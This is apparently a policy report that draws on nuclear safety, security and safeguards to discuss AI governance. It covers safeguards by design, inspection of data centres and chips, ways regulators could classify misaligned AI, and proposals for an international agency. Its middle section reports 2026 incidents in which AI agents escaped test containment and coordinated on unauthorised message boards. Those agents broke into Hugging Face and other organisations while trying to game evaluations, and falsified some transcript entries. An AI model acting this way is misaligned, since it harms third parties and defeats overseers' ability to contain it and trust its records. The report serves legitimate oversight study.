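The designer remains responsible for the plant, and the IAEA for the inspection plan. Many of the design changes for safeguards are small. *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design* (Whitlock, 2024) mentions wall brackets, cable ducts, instrument cabinets and places to attach seals, which cost little at the design stage and much more in a finished building. Other changes affect how inspectors track the fuel. Operators of Canada's CANDU reactors replace fuel while the reactor is running, so inspectors cannot wait for a shutdown to count it. Starting in the late 1970s, Canadian researchers helped develop detectors that register fuel leaving the core, and designers built them into the standard plant.

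| Stage | Decisions that help inspectors |
|---|---|
| Planning | Whether the buyer asks for safeguards features when inviting bids |
| Conceptual design | The form of the fuel, its route through the plant and the points where staff can measure it |
| Detailed design | Positions for cameras and seals, space for instruments, and which instruments the operator and the IAEA will share |
| Construction and commissioning | When inspectors compare the building with the drawings and test their equipment |
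| Operation | How staff do maintenance without blocking a camera or breaking a seal |
| Decommissioning | How little uranium the waste must contain before inspections can end |

Early talks are voluntary. A state doesn't have to send design information until it decides to build, and by then the designer has usually settled the fuel and the layout. A state with an Additional Protocol must declare its nuclear plans for the next ten years, which may alert the agency to a new type of reactor but doesn't oblige anyone to discuss it.

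If the talks start late, inspectors have to fit their equipment around existing structures, according to both the Belgian regulator, FANC (2022), and its Finnish counterpart. FANC warns that this limits the options, and that a later change for safety or security can make a carefully planned safeguards measure unusable.

The IAEA often cannot start talks with reactor designers itself. According to its *Safety, Security and Safeguards Interfaces and Challenges for Novel Advanced Reactors* (2022), it has no direct channel to them at the stage when it could help most. Some designers are new to the industry and know little about safeguards, and others do not want to share commercial details. Security planners have a similar problem, because the design basis threat is secret and the state may refuse to show it to a reactor company.

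### An underground reactor at Darlington

In April 2025, Canada's nuclear regulator licensed Ontario Power Generation to build a BWRX-300, a small boiling water reactor, at Darlington on Lake Ontario. The reactor will sit in a shaft roughly 35 metres deep. Putting a reactor underground affects safety, security and safeguards in different ways.

| Concern | How an underground hall helps | How it can make things harder |
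|---|---|---|
| Cooling after an accident | The ground shields the reactor from aircraft and storms | Water can collect around the equipment |
| Delaying intruders | There are few ways in, and guards have less to defend | Important equipment is close together, and attackers might flood it |
| Inspectors' access | Fuel can leave by only a few routes, so cameras can cover them all | Space for people and instruments is tight |

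According to the designer, pools of water above the reactor at Darlington should cool it for at least seven days without power or action by staff. That gives guards more time to regain control after an attack, provided the attackers have not damaged the pools or the pipes.

Suppose the designers of an underground hall plan only one entrance. This suits the guards and the safeguards inspectors, who have only one door to watch, but the safety engineer objects that a fire there would trap the staff. A second exit that opens only from the inside would let people escape, and an alarm, a seal and a camera would show whether anyone had used it. Adding this exit to the drawings is much easier than cutting another shaft later.

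Some other small reactors would arrive from the factory with the fuel already sealed inside. Staff would rarely handle fuel, which would reduce the chances of an accident or theft. One design would run for up to 30 years without refuelling. Inspectors could not look at the fuel during that time, so they would have to check it before the factory closed the vessel, then rely on seals and instruments. The factory might also be in a nuclear-armed state, where the IAEA has different inspection rights.

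### What the regulators found in 2023

Regulators from 11 countries examined such designs in the IAEA's *Safety, Security and Safeguards from a Regulatory Perspective* (2023), a report by the Small Modular Reactor Regulators' Forum. They describe joint reviews in only two countries, Canada and the United Kingdom, and neither country has fully integrated them.

Canada offers designers an optional review before they apply for a licence. Its first two phases cover 19 subjects, including one that combines robustness, security and safeguards. Specialists already work together to find conflicts, but the Forum expects further integration to be gradual. The Darlington design had gone through these phases by 2023. The later licence review also covered security and safeguards, though passing it does not prove that specialists in all three fields shaped the design.

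Britain's regulator assesses a design before or alongside an application to build it on a particular site. It has added safeguards to this process, and its safety and security specialists now meet jointly to discuss cybersecurity, but the Forum calls this "only the beginning" of closer integration. The Rolls-Royce SMR, a British design, entered the last step of the assessment in July 2024.

The Forum found several obstacles to integrated design. Each field has plenty of guidance, but there is little on combining them. New designs have too short a record to supply reliable data, and regulators would need more staff with different skills. The three methods the Forum reviewed are mostly conceptual. One, proposed for used-fuel stores, first merges the plant's own accounting with the IAEA's requirements, then fits safety to security and safety to safeguards, and finally combines the results. After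 each change, designers check whether the other functions still work.

The Forum's 28 "common positions" include putting security and safeguards staff on the design team, approaching the IAEA early and keeping the guards' cameras from interfering with the inspectors'. The Forum did not think regulators needed to change their basic principles for assessing each function.

The Forum was also wary of claims that safer reactors need fewer guards. Suppose an event that threatens the core occurs once in 1,000 years, and the cooling then fails in one of every 10,000 cases. The core would melt on average once in ten million years. Analysts cannot estimate how often sabotage occurs, so they assume that an attack happens. The chance of a melted core is then one in 10,000 if the attackers ignore the cooling system, and close to certain if they can destroy it. The company therefore has to show that attackers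 could not reach the cooling system, however rarely it fails by itself.

### What early design saves

There is little evidence on cost. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant is the usual example of early planning. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* dates the first talks with the IAEA to 1988, five years before construction began. There were no models to follow for a plant of that size, so an international forum spent four years developing recommendations. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) traces the lessons back to inspections at the American plant at West Valley in 1969.

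Even Rokkasho was not designed around inspection. *Safeguards for Reprocessing*, Thomas Thor's interview with someone who worked on the project, describes the French design as already "pretty much cast in stone". But the agency did get instruments for volume, flow and concentration built into the process, which would have been impossible later. The interviewee says the computer system handling the instruments' data replaces four or five inspectors during full operation. At $300,000 a year per inspector, that would save $1.2 million to $1.5 million annually. The plant was due to open in 1997 but has been delayed repeatedly, so this saving is still a forecast.

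A better comparison is between two plants that make plutonium fuel. At the Tokai plant, described earlier, powder built up in the handling boxes, and the operator spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment. At J-MOX, a larger plant under construction beside Rokkasho, the operator will have instruments to measure powder left in the boxes. Chew, Emmer and colleagues report in *J-MOX Project* that the IAEA began planning in 2005 and intends to use more than 20 automatic measuring systems and 50 cameras. Some of these systems are improved versions of equipment used at Tokai. The operator and the IAEA will share some instruments, so the agency has to find a secure way to split the signal and confirm that nobody has altered it.

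J-MOX also shows that early planning has costs. The original budget was based on the plant opening in 2012, but construction stopped after the Fukushima accident and did not fully resume until 2022. Chew and colleagues warn that further delays would mean paying staff for longer and replacing equipment that had aged before anyone used it. They give no total cost, and the Tokai figure includes the cleaning, so comparing the two plants does not establish how much early design saves.

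Operators also have limited reason to find out. They pay for the ducts and cabinets, while the IAEA's members pay for inspections, so spending more on design may mainly save the members money. A regulator that wants these features will probably have to require them.

### Planning a data centre for inspectors

A data centre's building may last for decades, but its owner replaces the chips every few years. Inspectors can therefore wait for later chips to include some features, but the building's layout is hard to change. The earliest decision is made at the chip factory, before construction. As Ansari notes, Nvidia already fuses secret keys into its H100 chips during manufacture, and a label added later would be much easier to fake. Inspectors face a similar problem with the factory-sealed reactor, since they have to rely on what happened before it arrived.

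| Feature | When to settle it |
|---|---|
| A secret key that identifies each chip | Before the factory makes the chip |
| Size of each hall, its power supply and the cable routes | Before construction |
| Space, power and ducts for sealed monitoring equipment | Before construction |
| A secure room where inspectors can repeat calculations | Before construction |
| The sealed monitors themselves | Later, if the building has space for them |
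| Software that checks a chip's location | Later, if the chip has a secure key |
| Reporting forms, capability tests and compute limits | Later |

Suppose a treaty bans undeclared training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and a developer plans a site with 20 halls. Each hall has a 45-megawatt supply, enough for about 32,000 H100 chips and their cooling. At the rate used earlier, one hall would need about 900 days to reach the limit. Inspectors would then worry mainly about halls working together, which they could detect by measuring the traffic between them.

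If a site has 20 halls and each has a direct cable to every other, there are 190 links to monitor. If all the cables run through one exchange room, 20 traffic meters are enough, but a fire or a saboteur in that room could cut off the whole site. Two exchange rooms, each connected to every hall, would need 40 meters and would keep the site running if one room failed. The safety staff should also check that the limits on traffic leave room for the logs they use to monitor AI agents. Moving the cables after the site opens would mean shutting down halls.

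Such a design will not last as long as the building. If new chips do twice as much work per watt, a hall with the same power supply reaches the limit in 450 days. After three such doublings, it reaches the limit in less than four months. The treaty would then have to either lower the power limit for each hall or require meters inside the chips.

No inspectorate exists yet for developers to consult, and companies are already building large sites. A national regulator could still require spare cabinets, separate power meters for each hall and accessible cable routes. These would also help the owner find faults, so they would be useful even if governments never agreed on a treaty.

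### Verification features in chips

Location checks are among the features closest to use. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply, which cannot travel faster than light. A chip in Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from a server in Singapore, so the round trip takes at least 17 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, unless someone has extracted the chip's key and answers from a closer machine. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind.

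Meters that count a chip's operations need more work. Ansari compares three approaches.

- The cheapest uses counters that H100 chips already contain. Nvidia made them for finding faults, and an owner who can change the chip's internal software may be able to falsify them.
- Another puts 10,000 tiny security circuits on each chip. With 40,000 transistors each, they would take up only about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that such small circuits leave enough room for protection against skilled attackers.
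- The third places a separate processor in a tamper-proof casing to watch everything entering and leaving the chip. It is easier to protect, but if it fails, the whole check fails, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and the separate processor for treaties. This seems sensible, but it would be years before a treaty could rely on the processor. Based on the development times given earlier, meters would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread.

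Nvidia says its newest systems extend the protected mode, in which a chip signs a statement of its software, to a rack of 72 chips. Ansari's claim that the mode does not work across several chips, repeated from an earlier source, is therefore out of date. However, a frontier training run uses many thousands of chips.

No chip will be completely secure against a government that has it in a laboratory. Ansari argues that chips only need to show evidence of tampering, as an IAEA seal does, because opening thousands of them one by one would be impractical. The argument is weaker if the government controls the factory, where it could put the same hidden flaw into every chip. Inspectors would then need to take apart randomly chosen chips and compare them with an agreed design.

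Some proposals go beyond verification and would make a chip slow down or stop unless an authority renewed its licence. Countries that import chips would have good reason to object, since the IAEA has no comparable power to shut down a reactor remotely. An off-switch would also give saboteurs a new target, because anyone who stole the licensing keys might be able to stop data centres that hospitals or power companies depend on. Governments are more likely to accept a device that measures how chips are used, and that they can inspect, than one that lets someone else turn the chips off.

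Some of these features could work on chips already in use. The H100's secure hardware could support location checks, and its counters could be adapted, but the tiny security circuits have to be built into new chips. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) favours building controls into hardware over restricting open models, but acknowledges that older chips are a problem, that very large numbers of chips are hard to check, and that people can run smaller models on ordinary computers. Verification features are therefore better suited to large training sites, where an inspector could require them on new chips and count by hand any older chips that lack them.

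## Placing a misaligned AI in the scheme

A nuclear regulator can assign a danger to safety, security or safeguards by asking who, if anyone, intended it. A misaligned AI complicates the answer in a way plutonium does not, because the model may work against the measures its developer uses to prevent its theft, without any person having told it to.

Regulators could treat a misaligned AI as a matter for safety, security or safeguards, or create a fourth function for it. Their choice affects who describes the worst case that defences must withstand, who responds, who investigates and what counts as success. Two cases that became public in July 2026 give some evidence on each option.

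### The two cases

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the models got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack.

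| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a test and advise that the test can continue. |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, security staff close the gaps they know about, and testing resumes. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again by another route. |
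| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which discloses an intrusion on 16 July. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. |

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI thinks the agents were mainly looking for answers, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

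OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the connection open, and the models attacked real systems as part of the exercise. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

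### A safety failure

The case for calling this a safety failure is that nobody intended it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to dangerous actions "that no human directed". A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The causes also resemble those of an industrial accident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI had monitors that could have caught the behaviour, but was not running them on these tests. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May.

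A safety regulator could require a developer to show, before a test, that its agents would stay contained if one barrier failed. After an incident, investigators would publish the causes so that other developers could look for the same faults. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which shows how useful early publication can be.

Safety analysts would have more trouble estimating the risk. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests. The agents also influenced one another. Of the 533 that were active on the message board in the hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. The board spread the failure among agents that should have been independent, much as the flood at Fukushima disabled generators at once. Unlike a flood, agents can look for another way in after engineers block the first one.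 OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within about a day after testing resumed.

### A security matter

Guards do not need to know an intruder's motive to stop the intrusion. Similarly, OpenAI had to defend its systems against agents that searched for weaknesses, combined them and shared what they found, whatever the cause of their behaviour. OpenAI's technical report compares this with coordinated attacks by human groups. Like disloyal employees, the agents also started with legitimate access to some internal systems.

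Security planners would therefore include the model in the design basis threat, along with its skills and the number of copies that might cooperate. OpenAI had built its earlier controls around its own understanding of the threat, so in effect it had written its own design basis, which no regulator had to approve.

OpenAI had to contain the models before it knew how capable they were as attackers, because the tests were meant to find that out. A planner could start from the previous model's results and add a wide margin, but would have to guess how wide to make it.

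The timing rule for guards and vaults applies here too. Just over three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and their first break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, which is ample time if they pause an activity within 30 minutes. But this assumes that staff act on the alert, and on 27 June they had an alert and let the test continue.

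The security response in early July was also too narrow. Staff closed the known gaps, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server. That might have been enough against an outside intruder, but OpenAI then ran copies of the same model on similar tests again. As in the Medicare case, staff repaired the weakness before anyone had properly examined why an agent was exploiting it.

### A safeguards matter

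A safety or security regulator still depends heavily on what a developer says about its own model. Safeguards inspectors check what states say about their own nuclear activities, and the same method could be applied to companies. A developer would declare its models, their capabilities and the measures that contain them, and outsiders would check whether the declaration was correct and complete.

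A declaration that covered only released models would have omitted the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In Anthropic's case, the error was in the description of the test environment. An inspector could have found it by trying the internet connection, without knowing anything about the model.

Checking what a model can do is harder because the model produces much of the evidence. Based on six cases, Rost hypothesizes that disclosure can restore oversight when the obstacle is a trade secret, but not when a system games its own evaluation or takes part in the oversight.

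METR's investigation ran into both problems. Agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, although the falsifications it found were only small, obvious trials. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, so the two accounts may not agree on how far the tampering went. The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the analysis. They did not notice it lying, but could not rule that out.

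Inspectors would also have been too slow to prevent the damage. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several groups of machines in under 13 hours, while the shortest IAEA detection goal is a month. Inspectors look for broken promises, and OpenAI had not promised any inspectorate that its agents would stay contained.

### A function of its own

OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly" into the usual categories of safety or security incidents. CyberScoop (2026) reports that the company considered the attack as much a failure of alignment as of security.

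The argument for a fourth function is that somebody has to work on the model's behaviour as well as the barriers around it. OpenAI found that the main model's attempts to cheat and probe its surroundings had increased during training, and that some of these attempts had earned rewards. Security staff studying the network would not have discovered this. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

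Specialists in misalignment would also measure success differently, by whether an agent given an impossible task stops and says so. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack. In Anthropic's tests, the newest of the three models stopped once it recognised that its target was real. The oldest continued, and the other, Mythos 5, went back to concluding that it was in a simulation. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. Good behaviour by most agents would not be enough, because even if 99% of 20,000 agents refuse to attack, there are still 200 that do not refuse.

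Investigating misalignment requires unusual access. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, its team had six days on site and could not run the main model. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions with METR and could remove non-public information, although METR says its report notes any important removals. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, which is the information most needed for a fourth function.

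A fourth function would also increase the number of pairs of functions that can conflict from three to six. OpenAI already had trouble getting a warning from one team to another, and a separate misalignment department could make that worse. The IAEA's advisory groups have been trying to bring safety and security closer together for similar reasons.

### What each label changes

The table applies each classification to the Hugging Face case.

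| Classification | Who sets the design basis | Who responds | Who investigates | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The developer proposes accidents and a regulator approves the list | Staff running the test | Accident investigators, who publish the causes | The agents stay contained even if one barrier fails |
| Security | The state describes the model as an attacker | The security team, with help from a national cyber agency | Security specialists and police, who keep many details secret | Staff stop the agents before they reach Hugging Face |
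| Safeguards | An inspectorate decides what developers must declare and how soon it must detect errors | The developer, while inspectors report to their board | Inspectors using their own instruments | Outsiders find an omission or false claim in time to act |
| Separate function | Misalignment specialists, using tests of each model | A duty team that can stop any run | Researchers with access to the model and its training data | The agents stop and report that a task is impossible |

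In July OpenAI did nearly all of this itself. It chose the assumptions, supplied the responders, and led the investigation with help from the security company CrowdStrike and a separate study by METR and Redwood. No regulator had told it beforehand what the tests had to withstand.

Safety fits the Anthropic case best. The company and its partner each misunderstood how the test environment worked, and checking the connection would probably have prevented all three break-ins. Classifying it as a security case would still matter to the affected organisations, which needed to replace stolen passwords and find out what the intruder had seen.

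### The engineering view

Some people see no need for a special category for misaligned AI. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has long compared AI safety to the reliability of jet engines, which engineers achieved through careful design and testing. He favours AI systems whose built-in objectives and limits constrain what they can do. On this view, an agent that breaks into another company is a badly engineered product, and talk of AI systems escaping human control distracts from fixing it.

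Anthropic similarly considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Some of OpenAI's evidence also supports this view. In a test after the attack, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the software and instructions from its public ChatGPT product. Better engineering would have prevented much of the harm.

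That does not tell a regulator which failures the engineers should assume. They can test a jet engine against birds and ice without expecting it to search for a gap in the test procedure. OpenAI followed ordinary engineering practice in early July when it repaired a known fault and resumed testing, but the agents found another fault. The engineering view is persuasive about the remedies, but engineers still need to assume, as security planners do, that an opponent will adapt.

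### How institutions classify it now

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, alongside unreliable performance, which makes it mainly a safety matter in nuclear terms. The OECD's incident monitor also uses the word "malfunction" for the Anthropic case in its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), but the entry is machine-written and does not represent the organisation's official view.

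Developers who follow the EU code of practice have to consider a misaligned model both as a source of accidents and as a possible intruder. The code lists loss of control among four systemic risks they must assess, together with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its security measures also treat a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems or commits sabotage as an insider threat.

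Company frameworks come closer to treating misalignment as a separate function. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 distinguished protections against a misaligned model from protections against malicious users. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 had a separate, exploratory section on misalignment. But after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI added its new misalignment procedure to its existing safety incident plan. The procedure will specify which teams must take part and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

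These documents mostly concern what developers should do. None of them treats misalignment as a safeguards matter in the nuclear sense, and no treaty yet requires governments to declare their models to an inspectorate.

### Who should take charge, and what is left over

The safety regulator seems the best choice to take charge of misaligned AI. It could hold the developer responsible even when nobody meant any harm, and publish most of what it learned. But it should use a security planner's assumptions and require developers to plan for many capable copies of a model working together. Misalignment specialists could work within the safety regulator, with access to training records, and outside inspectors could check the developer's claims. The evidence for this arrangement comes from only a few incidents at two companies, which wrote most of the accounts themselves.

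The scheme would still not cover some cases, such as a copy of a published model misbehaving on a stranger's computer. A safety regulator would have no licence holder to instruct, and inspectors would have no declaration to check.

Another gap concerns models that obey the wrong people. If a company's leaders secretly train a model to favour their interests over its users', the model's behaviour is not an accident, because its developers intended it. Security staff may answer to the same leaders. Inspectors could look for the hidden purpose only if the company or its government had agreed to let them.

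Agents from different companies might also cooperate. METR notes that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. If two companies' agents used the same board, each company would have only part of the record and could stop only its own agents. A regulator that approved each company's defences separately might never have considered the two groups together.

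## Dividing the functions in an international AI agency

If AI agents from companies in two countries cooperated, neither country's regulator would see everything the agents did. That is one argument for an international AI agency, and since 2023 companies, researchers and governments have published many proposals for one. Several use the IAEA's name, but they differ on which of its functions to copy.

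### Nine proposals compared

OpenAI's May 2023 proposal gave a single authority the power to inspect, audit and restrict AI systems. Two months later, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) split the work among four possible bodies. One would assess the science, another would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a third would develop AI and spread access to it, and a fourth would do safety research.

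*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would examine governments instead of companies. It would certify countries whose regulators enforced a minimum standard, and certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified ones. The scheme would not cover military AI.

The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI preferred lighter institutions. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards and a fund for countries with less capacity. The body thought states might later need an agency with verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious. The General Assembly has since adopted terms of reference for the panel and the dialogue, as the World Internet Conference notes.

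Belfield proposed an International AI Agency with three tasks (setting standards, monitoring compliance and sharing benefits), supported by a separate agreement on chip exports. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, proposed much stricter controls in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under its draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Owners would have to move all but small clusters of chips to monitored sites. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

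In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that the US government help launch a standards body, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (6abc) describes an international body that would help set protocols for new models, and reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea. In September the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In October about 400 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026).

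| Proposal | Safety standards | Security standards | Verification | Incident reporting | Sharing of benefits | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2023) | Yes | Required levels of security | Inspections and audits | None described | None described | Limits on deployment |
| Ho and colleagues | Yes | No separate set | Perhaps, by the standards body | No separate system | Yes, by another body | Mostly left to states |
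| Trager and colleagues | A minimum for each country | No separate set | Checks on national regulators | No separate system | Trade among certified countries | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
| UN advisory body | Exchange of existing standards | No separate set | None for now | No separate system | Fund, training and data | None |
| Belfield | Yes | Yes | Remote checks, later site audits | No separate system | Research and access to AI | No large chip exports |
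| MIRI | A ban on large training runs | Monitored sites for chips | Chip tracking and inspections | Reports of suspected violations | Continued use of existing AI | Sanctions, with force as a last resort |
| Hassabis | Benchmarks and protocols | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Norway-Finland call | Common standards | No separate set | An institution to "enable verification" | Shared reports of serious incidents | Access to expertise and testing | None, but states would meet |
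| Scientists' letter | Good practice on alignment | Containment standards | None described | Compulsory, later public | None described | None described |

Only the last two proposals, which came after the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, make accident reporting a central task. Neither includes a penalty. Researchers wrote the proposals with serious penalties, and no government has adopted any of them.

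### One agency for everything

OpenAI's authority and Belfield's agency would each combine safety, security and verification. The boldest nuclear precedent is the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the UN in 1946. Under it, an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials for a bomb and run all dangerous nuclear work. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and rivals will see any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead the same way.

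The IAEA was what governments could agree on a decade later, and they gave it a standing right to inspect only for safeguards. Belfield blurs the line between safeguards and the other two functions when he writes that the IAEA monitors the safety and security of power plants to ensure compliance, and when he uses "safeguards" for AI safety standards. His agency would therefore check companies' safety practices inside their data centres. Governments refused to give the IAEA a comparable power over nuclear plants after both Chernobyl and Fukushima. That doesn't make his proposal wrong, but the IAEA's success is not evidence that governments would accept it.

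A single agency also lets a dispute over one function affect the others. In June 1994 North Korea withdrew from the IAEA in a dispute over inspections, and so it also left the organisation through which governments cooperate on reactor safety. On the other hand, staff in one building can work together to examine an unexplained loss like the one at THORP.

MIRI's draft would also put one organisation in charge, but it leaves out most of what a safety regulator does. Inspectors would check compliance with a ban, which is closer to the IAEA's work than judging whether a developer has been careful enough. The drawback is that every member, including the two leading AI powers, would have to stop training larger models.

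### Separate bodies for separate jobs

Ho and colleagues, the UN advisory body and the October letter all propose institutions with narrower tasks. A narrow body can do useful work without wider agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, because the United States, China and several other states have not ratified it. Its preparatory commission in Vienna still runs about 300 monitoring stations worldwide, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

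An AI incident registry could also start work before governments agree on anything else. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed the scientists' letter, sees sharing information about incidents as the main value of the proposed body, and compares it to how the whole aviation industry learns from one crash. He told Australia's public broadcaster that countries could cooperate on reporting without adopting the same rules, according to the news site Arab48 (2026).

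The comparison with test monitoring is limited because a seismic station detects an explosion whether or not the responsible government cooperates, while a registry contains only what developers report. The letter calls for compulsory reporting, but an international body set up by consultation would have no authority over a company in California or Hangzhou, so national legislatures would have to make reporting compulsory.

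Separate bodies also need a way to pass cases to one another. If a registry received a report of unexplained computation at a data centre, it would have to decide whether to tell an inspectorate. Developers would report less if they expected every mistake to become evidence of a treaty violation, so governments would have to agree in advance on what the registry could share. They might let it pass on facts but not the developer's own analysis of its errors.

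### Certifying national regulators

The scheme by Trager and colleagues leaves governments to regulate their own companies and provides for checks on whether they do. In September 2024 other AI researchers made a similar proposal, according to Fortune (2024). They called for national authorities, and for an international body to ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure and "tripwires". Tripwires are warning signs, agreed in advance, that oblige a developer to act.

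Nuclear regulators already receive visits of this kind, but nobody issues a certificate. Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's government went on claiming compliance after a critical review, which suggests how a weak certificate would fail.

Aviation has a stronger version. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's regulator did not meet international safety standards and barred Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States until September 2023. The airlines lost business because of their regulator's failings, which gave them a reason to press their government for improvements.

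That penalty worked because Mexico needed the American market more than the United States needed Mexican airlines. Most leading AI developers are in the United States, and few governments would cut off American AI products over a bad audit. An organisation whose audits had consequences only for small countries would miss most of the danger. Certification also checks how a government supervises companies, so it would reveal little about a project the government ran itself.

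Belfield sees the difference between his agency and this scheme as one of degree, and his chip agreement would in practice certify states too. Nuclear experience supports using certification for safety and security, and international inspectors to check promises between states. A regime could use both and start with whichever promises governments were ready to make.

### Civil technology in return for inspection

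States rarely accept inspectors without getting something in return. President Eisenhower set out the original nuclear bargain in his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the UN in December 1953. The United States and other suppliers would help countries use nuclear energy for power, medicine and farming, and the recipients would promise to use it only for peaceful purposes.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty turned this into a general exchange. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted safeguards. In return, all parties agreed to share civil nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. Parties may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards.

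India's first nuclear test, in 1974, exposed the weakness of the early supply conditions. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied its heavy water, both for peaceful use but without IAEA inspection. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1992 they agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states with safeguards on all their nuclear activities. In 2008 they exempted India at the urging of the United States, which wanted a closer relationship with it, even though India kept its weapons and left its military plants uninspected.

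Still, the bargain attracted most countries. Belfield counts 178 IAEA members, equal to 92% of the number of UN member states. Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, argue that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping others from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt there will be an AI agreement until the leading powers reach a similar understanding.

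### Chips in return for oversight

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would apply the nuclear model to chips instead of reactors. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant with its standards. A country that failed could qualify again later. The agreement would exclude ordinary chips and cover less than 1% of high-end chips, or about one in 400,000 of all chips. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to take part, because the supply chain runs through them.

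O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) proposes a similar plan. In Hatz's summary, members would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out.

Belfield argues that the threat of a chip embargo would be effective because a country cannot stockpile chips for long before they become outdated. Suppose a country has half as much computing power as the leading developer when its suppliers cut it off. If the leader's computing power doubles every year, the country will have one sixteenth as much as the leader after three years. But as training becomes more efficient, the country could still build more capable models with the chips it has. The embargo would keep the country behind the leader, but it would not keep the country's models below a fixed level of danger.

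The two bargains also involve different goods. A country that buys reactor fuel gets electricity, whereas one that buys AI chips gets the equivalent of an enrichment plant, which nuclear exporters are most reluctant to sell. Suppliers could offer something safer, such as computing time in their own data centres or access to finished models, but buyers know that suppliers could withdraw these at any moment. Brazil and Iran both built enrichment plants partly to avoid depending on foreign fuel.

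| Party | What it would gain | What it would give up | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies in the chip supply chain | Protection from competitors with laxer rules | Some sales | Yes, if Washington leads |
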